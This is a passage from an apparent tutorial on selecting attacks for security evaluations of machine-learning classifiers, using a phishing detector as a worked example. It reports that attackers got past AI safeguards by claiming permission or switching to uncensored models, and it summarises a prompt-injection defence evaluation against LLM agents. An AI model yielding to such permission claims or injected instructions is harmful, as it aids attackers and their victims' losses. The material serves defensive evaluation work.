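One model represents a system as a network of steps an attacker might take, such as breaking into a web server and then moving to a database. The defender divides a fixed budget B among the steps. The more the defender spends on a step, the more it costs an attacker to use it, although some steps are harder to defend than others. In each round, the defender divides the budget, the attacker sees the division and chooses a route, and the defender then learns which steps the attacker used. At the start, the defender knows none of the steps and spends nothing.

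The defender's rule is to give each known step a share of the budget proportional to

β^(−n/w),

where n is the number of times attackers have used the step, w measures how hard the step is to defend, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The share grows with every attack on that step. Imagine a team that divides its hours among cropped logos, blurred logos and logos replaced with text, all equally hard to defend against (w = 1). If β is 0.8 and the team has seen three cropped logos, one blurred logo and no replaced ones, it spends 61% of its hours on cropping, 39% on blurring and none on replacement. A very small β would move nearly everything to the most frequently attacked step. The paper's version of the rule moves β closer to 1 as rounds go by, so that a single new attack changes the division less and less.

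Barth and colleagues compare this defender with a proactive one who knows the whole system from the beginning but has to choose one division of the budget and keep it. They prove that after T attacks, the attacker's average profit is higher against the reactive defender by at most

B√(ln E / 2T) + B(ln E + v) / T,

where E is the number of steps and v the average of 1/w. With ten steps that are equally hard to defend (w = 1), the difference is at most 14% of the budget after 100 attacks and 1.1% after 10,000. It approaches zero even if the attacker knows the defender's rule and doesn't behave rationally.

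A reactive defender can also do better than a proactive one who guesses wrong. If only one of ten equally hard targets is valuable to attackers and the defender doesn't know which, a proactive defender has to protect all ten equally. The attacker's return on spending is ten times what it would be if the whole budget protected the valuable target. A reactive defender learns which target is valuable by watching which one attackers choose.

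The result depends on several conditions:

- No single attack is ruinous, so the defender survives to use what they learn.
- The defender can move the budget from one defence to another without penalty.
- The defender sees the attacks.
- There are many rounds.
- Each extra dollar of defence makes an attack steadily more expensive. A patch that closes a hole completely doesn't fit the model.

A phishing detector meets some of the conditions for waiting until attacks appear. A bank can survive the loss of a few customers' passwords, attacks are frequent, and analysts can work on cropped logos one week and blurred ones the next. But the team never sees the phishing pages that the detector confidently allows, so a rule that assigns hours based on observed attacks would assign none to the most successful ones. Random audits of allowed pages would partly fix this. The defender also can't recover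 money spent on training a robust model if phishers change their methods.

Barth and colleagues accept that reactive defence is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no later chance to respond. For example, if the detector also protects officials with access to state secrets, the defender should prepare for a spy before one appears. For other attacks, they advise defenders to invest in monitoring and in the ability to release patches quickly, and to consider all past attacks, giving less weight to older ones. Biggio and colleagues, who generally favour proactive defence and share a co-author with Barth's paper, acknowledge its result in a footnote.

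### What happens when attacks get cheaper

The phisher's search cost $950, of which $600 was labour. If labour fell below $220, the phisher would earn more from the search than from simple edits such as cropping a logo, even if defences stayed the same. An evaluator who had ruled out the search because of its cost would then have to reconsider it.

Language-model agents can already break some defences against adversarial examples on their own, a job that normally takes an expert. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the best combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises but only 37% of real ones, whose code is harder to work with. Among single models, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%, although they did almost equally well on the exercises (79% and 75%). In the first version of the paper, four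 months earlier, the best result was 21% of real defences broken.

These scores date from July 2025, and models have improved greatly since, so current agents can probably break more than 37%. Agents have also invented new attacks, but *Claudini* points out that the ones its agents discovered require access to the target model's gradients, which a phisher attacking a commercial detector doesn't have. Agents make it less work to exploit the access an attacker already has, but they don't by themselves provide more access.

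Tests of AI models on other kinds of hacking suggest how far the price of skilled work has fallen. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network every time they completed the test. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, while its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and $429 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The models worked without human help, but the testers had disabled the models' safeguards (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Breaking into a network is a different task from evading a classifier, so an evaluator can't simply replace the phisher's $600 with $168.

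The gains also vary with task difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category.

*Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs of conversations with AI models that Cisco Talos found on attackers' computers. The attackers used AI to write malware, scale up criminal campaigns and search for vulnerabilities. Safeguards rarely stopped them. Most attackers told the model that they had permission, and one whose model wouldn't cooperate switched to an uncensored version. Skill still made a large difference. Beginners produced working programs that did little and that they could hardly improve, while experts built sophisticated tools.

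The logs come from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, and evading classifiers isn't one of the three uses that Biasini identifies. The logs are still some evidence that AI will save the most effort for attackers who already know what they are doing. Against the phishing detector, a skilled phisher may soon need little effort to use the search software, while a beginner may do no better with it than by cropping logos.

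Lower attack costs also weaken deterrence. In the game above, the robust detector deters the phisher because a 20% chance of $2,000 is worth only $400, less than the $950 the search costs. Computing, accounts and the risk of getting caught make up $350 of that, so labour would have to fall below $50 before the phisher attacked the robust detector too. The defender has little control over the price of labour but can keep the other costs high, for example by making new accounts harder to get.

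### How much warning does a defender get?

A defender who can build a defence in a day loses little by waiting for the attack, but may lose a lot if the defence takes a year to build. Suppose someone publishes a new attack today, and the defence against it costs K and takes D weeks to build. With probability π, attackers will adopt the attack after W weeks and then cause losses of ℓ a week until the defence is ready.

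A defender who starts now pays K whatever happens and is exposed for D − W weeks at most. A defender who waits pays K only if the attack appears, but is then exposed for all D weeks. Starting now therefore has the lower expected cost if

π > K / (K + ℓ × m),

where m is either D or W, whichever is shorter. Here are the thresholds for a defence that costs $60,000 against an attack that does $10,000 of damage a week:

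| Time to build the defence | Time until attackers adopt the method | Start now if the probability of adoption is above |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 26 weeks | 33% |
| 12 weeks | 4 weeks | 60% |
| 1 week | 26 weeks | 86% |

The last row describes most simple changes to a phishing page. Konstantin Berlin of Sophos bet that the company could block most published attacks within hours of seeing them used widely. A defender who can respond that quickly is usually right to wait.

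In the second row, attackers adopt the method after only four weeks, so starting early saves only four weeks of losses and is harder to justify. A defender who expects so little warning has to prepare before anyone publishes the attack, or find a way to build defences faster.

Little evidence exists on how long attackers take to adopt a method against classifiers, and the known times vary widely. Spammers added noise to their images almost at once. But only about four groups are known to have copied one hidden message for AI malware scanners in the 15 months after it first appeared, although copying it takes no skill.

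The release of open-weight models is a rough guide to when defenders should prepare for attacks that depend on capable AI, because anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On tasks that both could solve reliably, one open-weight model cost $0.28 a task and the comparable closed model cost $12.50. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. The gap does not guarantee them that time, since the attackers in the Talos logs often got what they wanted from closed models, and AISI did not test the evasion of classifiers.

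Cheaper attacks are more likely to be adopted, which favours starting now, but they may also shorten the warning, which reduces what an early start can save. One way to deal with this is to build the defence early and leave it switched off. The defender of the phishing detector could train the robust model now and keep the ordinary one running until audits show that attacks have passed the break-even share, 4.8% of pages in the example. This costs the full $60,000 at once, but the detector loses no accuracy in the meantime, and the switch might take hours instead of 12 weeks. It works only if the audits are large and frequent enough to detect the attack.

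## How can an evaluator choose the attacks, step by step?

An evaluator can choose the attacks in nine steps:

1. State the decision that the evaluation has to inform.
2. List the attackers, their goals and every point where they can enter the system.
3. List candidate attacks, including ones that avoid the model.
4. Remove the infeasible attacks and record why.
5. Estimate the value of each remaining attack to the attacker, as a range.
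6. Add the planned defence and rank the attacks again.
7. Keep one test of the strongest attacker as a bound.
8. Set a budget and a stopping rule.
9. Report the results and what would reopen the choice.

Here are the steps applied to the phishing detector, with invented figures throughout.

### The decision and the ways in

The detector's vendor has trained a new logo classifier on cropped, blurred and otherwise edited logos, and must decide whether to release it alone or change another part of the system at the same time. That depends on what phishers would do next, so the evaluator needs to find the attack that would be most profitable once the new classifier is in use. If the vendor instead wanted to advertise that the classifier withstands small pixel changes, the evaluator would test the classifier against such changes.

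The evaluator lists two attackers. Ordinary phishers earn $2,000 from a page that gets through, while the spy would gain far more from one official's password.

To find the entry points, the evaluator follows a page through the whole system and finds a rule that saves computing time by allowing pages on long-established, reputable sites without running any classifiers. Cylance's detector had a similar shortcut, a list of trusted software that researchers used to get malicious files past it.

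### Five candidate attacks

| Attack | What it needs | Feasible for a phisher? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple page edits | Control of the page | Yes |
| Query-based search | Software that produces variants, and a subscription that shows which ones reach the blocklist | Yes, but slowly |
| Transfer from a surrogate | Similar pages to train on, and machine-learning skills | Yes, for a skilled phisher |
| Gradient attack with stolen weights | A copy of the detector's parameters, or weights | No |
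| Hosting on a hijacked reputable site | Access to a site that someone has broken into | Yes |

The evaluator removes the gradient attack because a phisher would have to break into the vendor's network to get the weights. An intruder who managed that could instead add a phishing site to the list of reputable ones. Recording this reason is useful because it may later stop being true, for example if the vendor moves the detector into a browser.

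Using a hijacked site would not appear on a list of machine-learning attacks, because it works by keeping the page away from the classifiers. The evaluator found this attack only by examining the rules.

### Value as a range

As before, value is expected gain minus full cost. The lowest values in the table use the lowest chance of success and the highest cost, and the highest values use the highest chance and the lowest cost. For simple edits, the lowest value is 25% × $2,000 − $90 = $410.

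| Attack | Chance of success | Full cost | Value per page | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple page edits | 25–45% | $50–$90 | $410 to $850 | $630 |
| Hijacked site | 30–60% | $250–$550 | $50 to $950 | $500 |
| Query-based search | 50–70% | $750–$1,150 | −$150 to $650 | $250 |
| Transfer from a surrogate | 10–30% | $400–$1,000 | −$800 to $200 | −$300 |

The evaluator can drop an attack if its highest value is below another attack's lowest value. This rules out the surrogate attack, which earns at most $200, because simple edits earn at least $410. The ranges of the remaining three attacks overlap, so any of them could be the phisher's best choice.

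### Ranking again after the defence

Suppose the new classifier cuts the success rate of simple edits to between 2% and 8% and doesn't affect the other attacks. The edits are now worth between −$50 and $110, with a middle estimate of $30. Hosting on a hijacked site now ranks first at $500, followed by the search at $250.

The surrogate attack also returns to the list. Its value has not risen, but no alternative is now certain to earn more than $200, the most the surrogate attack could be worth. An evaluator who deleted it after the first ranking would have missed this.

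The phisher's best expected profit falls by only 21%, from $630 to $500. When simple edits and the search were the only attacks considered, the same defence seemed to cut it by 60%. The vendor can achieve that larger reduction by also removing the rule for reputable sites. If pages on hijacked sites then got through only 10% of the time, hijacking would lose $200 a page, and the search would be the best choice at $250. A phisher could combine hijacking with the search, but the combination would cost about $1,350 and would have to succeed more than 80% of the time to beat the search alone. Without the rule, however, the classifiers must check more pages and will wrongly block some legitimate ones.

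### The estimate that could change the choice

Before testing anything, the evaluator can vary one estimate at a time across its range and keep the others at their middle values. These are the results with the new classifier in place and the rule still active:

| Estimate varied | Range | Value of hijacked site | Value of search | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked site: chance of success | 30–60% | $200 to $800 | $250 | Search, if the chance is below 32.5% |
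| Hijacked site: cost | $250–$550 | $350 to $650 | $250 | Hijacked site |
| Search: chance of success | 50–70% | $500 | $50 to $450 | Hijacked site |
| Search: cost | $750–$1,150 | $500 | $50 to $450 | Hijacked site |

Varying the estimates for edits and the surrogate within these ranges never makes either attack rank first. The evaluator should therefore start by measuring how often pages on reputable sites get through, because only that estimate could by itself change which attack ranks first.

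An estimate of how hard a feature is to change may matter for one system and not for another. Allagan and colleagues had treated a site's security certificate as easy to change, then tested the effect of assuming it was as hard to change as the length of a domain's registration. The median minimal evasion cost rose from 2 to 3 for the detector with eight features, but stayed at 2 for the one with all 30, because attackers could make other easy changes.

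The best attack also depends on how much the attacker earns from a successful page. At the middle estimates, no attack is profitable if that gain is below about $890. Hijacked sites are the best choice from there up to about $3,670, and the search is best above that. The evaluator has to test the search because the spy's gain is in that highest range.

Changing one estimate at a time misses combinations, such as a hijacked site that is both more expensive and less successful than expected. Adversarial risk analysis deals with this by treating everything the defender doesn't know about the attacker as random. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) and *Adversarial classification* (2018) both draw many random versions of the attacker's preferences and chances of success, then find the best attack for each version. The share of draws in which an attack is best is the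 estimated probability that the attacker will choose it.

If every value within the ranges above is equally likely, the hijacked site ranks first in about 83% of draws and the search in about 17%. Edits and the surrogate almost never rank first. The evaluator can use these shares to divide the testing time, although they are only as reliable as the ranges they come from. *Adversarial classification* uses gamma distributions instead of equal likelihood, because an analyst can set one from a best guess and an opinion about how far off that guess might be.

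The simulation also assumes that phishers choose attacks by comparing profits. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) lists uncertainty about how the opponent reasons, or "concept uncertainty", separately from uncertainty about facts and outcomes. For example, a phisher who copies whatever worked for a friend would keep cropping logos for a while after it stopped being profitable.

### Ranking attacks with a questionnaire

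*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates much of the ranking. A language model first rewords 33 questions to suit the system. Someone who knows the system then answers them with one attacker in mind. The questions cover the harm that various attacks would do, the attacker's access and knowledge, and the type of model and data. FRAME combines the answers with success rates that a language model extracted from published papers. In a manual check of 50 extracted records, the average accuracy score was 0.8.

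For an attack that takes place entirely on computers, the risk score is

score = 10 × F × R × I,

where F is feasibility, R the published success rate and I the harm, each between 0 and 1. An attack with F = 0.9, R = 0.8 and I = 0.75 scores 5.4. To get F, the method multiplies the ratings for everything the attack requires, takes the logarithm and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack on the list gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0. The scores therefore rank attacks on one system and are not probabilities. (The printed formula for I falls as harm increases, which contradicts the paper's own description. Subtracting the printed product from 1 would fix it.)

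Separate rules set an attack's score to zero when the attacker cannot carry it out. For example, the gradient attack with stolen weights would score zero for a phisher who knows little about the model and sees only the blocklist.

One of the six systems in the study was an email filter that detects phishing, among other threats. The attacker could send emails and see whether they arrived. The method ranked these attacks highest:

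| Attack on the email filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Evasion by repeated queries | 7.48 |
| Evasion with a surrogate trained on similar data | 6.87 |
| Evasion with a surrogate trained on the filter's own training data | 6.48 |
| Reconstructing emails from the training data | 6.22 |
| Finding out whether a given email was in the training data | 4.47 |

As in the phishing example, attacks using repeated queries rank above those using a surrogate. The list also includes two privacy attacks that an evaluator focused only on evasion could easily forget. But it covers only attacks on machine learning, so it leaves out hijacked sites, and the score doesn't include what the attacker would earn or spend. The experts who reviewed the method asked for another question about the number of queries, since monitoring may expose attacks that need many.

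The six systems' developers and researchers agreed with the choice of top-ranked attacks, and a panel of three experts gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. However, both groups saw the rankings without first making their own, which makes agreement more likely, and nobody attacked the systems to check the scores.

Shapira and colleagues also show how to re-rank attacks after adding a defence. For a model that scores product reviews, they multiplied the scores of the two evasion attacks by 0.3, their success rate after adversarial training. This moved the attacks from first and second place (5.98 and 5.59) to fourth and fifth (1.80 and 1.68). The calculation exaggerates the benefit of the defence, because the original score already includes a success rate. If a defence reduced an attack's success from 40% to 30%, the score would fall by 70% instead of 25%. The new rate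 also comes from published tests, so it doesn't include attacks designed for this defence.

The method is therefore useful for screening a long list, particularly for someone who doesn't know the research. An evaluator can't use it to decide whether an attack is worth the attacker's effort or whether a new defence works.

### One test of the strongest attacker

The evaluator removed the gradient attack from the ranking but should still run it once, with weights supplied by the vendor. If 95% of the altered pages get through, the vendor learns how much the detector depends on keeping its weights secret. If only 40% do, phishers who know less and are limited to the same changes will probably do no better. Other kinds of attack, such as hosting the page elsewhere, might exceed 40%, and so might a better gradient attack.

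Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, offer a way to choose that gradient attack. They divided well-known attacks into parts and recombined them. An attack needs a loss (four options), a way of weighting the features (three), a norm (three) and a method for taking steps (four). It can also start from a random point or not, and use a change of variables that keeps values within the valid range or not. That makes

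4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks,

of which 568 were new. The attacker's budget is the size of the change plus θ times the computing time, where θ is larger for attackers who are short of computing power.

To compare attacks, the researchers recorded the model's accuracy under each attack at every budget. The lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget forms a baseline, and an attack ranks higher the closer it stays to the baseline overall. Here is an invented example with two attacks and three budgets:

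| | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget | Total distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 20% | 10% | 25 points |
| Attack B | 40% | 30% | 5% | 10 points |
| Baseline | 40% | 20% | 5% | |

Attack B ranks higher, although attack A is better at the medium budget. So an evaluator with a particular budget in mind should look at the curves as well as the ranking.

None of the 576 attacks was the best at every budget. The ranking also changed with the defence. In one setting with handwritten digits, the ten best attacks on an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 on an adversarially trained one. An evaluator who chose the gradient attack before the vendor retrained the classifier might therefore be using one of the weakest attacks. Rankings on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to any of the six other datasets, including one of features from 10,000 phishing and legitimate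 pages, so a good attack on an image benchmark may be a poor choice for a phishing detector.

Sheatsley and colleagues gave every attacker full access to the model and let them change features without building a working page. Their method can help an evaluator choose among computed attacks, but it can't show whether a phisher could carry one out or would prefer to crop a logo.

### Budget, stopping rule and the meaning of each result

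With 20 working days, the evaluator might spend five on hijacked sites, seven on the search, two each on edits and the surrogate, and four on the gradient attack. The search gets the most time because someone has to write the software. The hijacked-site test comes first because its result matters most for the decision. The evaluator can publish test pages on old, reputable sites that the vendor owns instead of breaking into anyone's site.

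The evaluator can stop testing when the 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate lies entirely above the 32.5% threshold. If 45 of 100 test pages get through, the interval runs from about 35% to 55%, so the evaluator can stop. With the same rate among 50 pages, the interval would start at 31% and the test would have to continue. Stopping as soon as the result looks clear would increase the risk of a false conclusion, so the evaluator should decide in advance when to check, say after 100 and 200 pages. The evaluator might stop searching for a better attack when two more days of work raise the success rate by less than two percentage points.

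The evaluator should also write down in advance what the vendor should do after each result. If hijacked sites succeed more than 32.5% of the time, the vendor should remove the rule when it releases the classifier. If they succeed less often, it can release the classifier and keep the rule. If the interval still includes 32.5% after 200 pages, the test is inconclusive and the vendor has to decide on other grounds.

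Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, examined defences that check an AI agent's actions against fixed rules before those actions take effect. They published a protocol first and added a test in a later version of the paper. The protocol assumes that the attacker knows the defence and its rules and controls some of the text the agent reads, but cannot change the model or the checks. The metrics include the attack success rate, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much extra computing the defence needs.

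Under the protocol, if attack success stays near zero against a strong, optimised adaptive attack, that is evidence that these defences are better than the earlier ones that adaptive attacks broke. If attack success rises sharply, researchers have again relied on static tests that don't measure security.

The researchers tested one such defence, Progent, with a small open-weight model in simulated banking, messaging and office applications. They ran everything three times and averaged the results:

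| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent stopped most attacks, but the agent completed far fewer of its ordinary tasks. We cannot judge the defence from the office application, because no attack worked there even without it.

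The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which suggests that it was weak. Choosing the better attack for each application would give an average success rate of 4.8%, not 2.6%. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may have been weak and that they didn't try an optimised one. By their own protocol, the result doesn't yet count as evidence that the defence withstands a strong attacker. Without the protocol, a reader might easily have taken 2.6% as proof that it does. The researchers also work for a company that builds its security tools on this kind of defence, which is another reason to write down the criteria beforehand.

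### When to choose again

The choice of attacks rests on estimates that can become outdated. For the phishing detector, the evaluator should revisit the choice if the weights leak, the vendor changes the rules about which pages the classifiers see, an audit of allowed pages finds an unlisted attack, or labour costs fall. At the middle estimates, the search would rank above the hijacked site if the search's labour cost fell from $600 a page to below $350.

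Attackers might also share their costs. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* that an attacker searching for an adversarial example usually throws away the other queries and answers, which another attacker could use to train a surrogate. The first could sell this data to the second, or they could split the cost of the queries. Suppose $600 of the $700 middle estimate for the surrogate attack goes into building the surrogate. If ten phishers shared it, each would pay $60 instead of $600, and the attack would earn $240 a page instead of losing $300, making it almost as profitable as the search.

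For a reader to judge the chosen attackers, a report should state:

- the decision or claim that the evaluation was meant to inform;
- each attacker's goal, and what they know, can change and can observe in each part of the system;
- every attack the evaluator considered, with the reason for each removal;
- the estimated gains and costs, as ranges, with their sources;
- which estimate could change the selection, and at what value;
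- how the evaluator adapted each attack to the final version of the defence;
- the time, money and queries spent on each attack, and why testing stopped;
- the results for each attack against the whole system, with the strongest-attacker test shown separately;
- the events that would reopen the choice.
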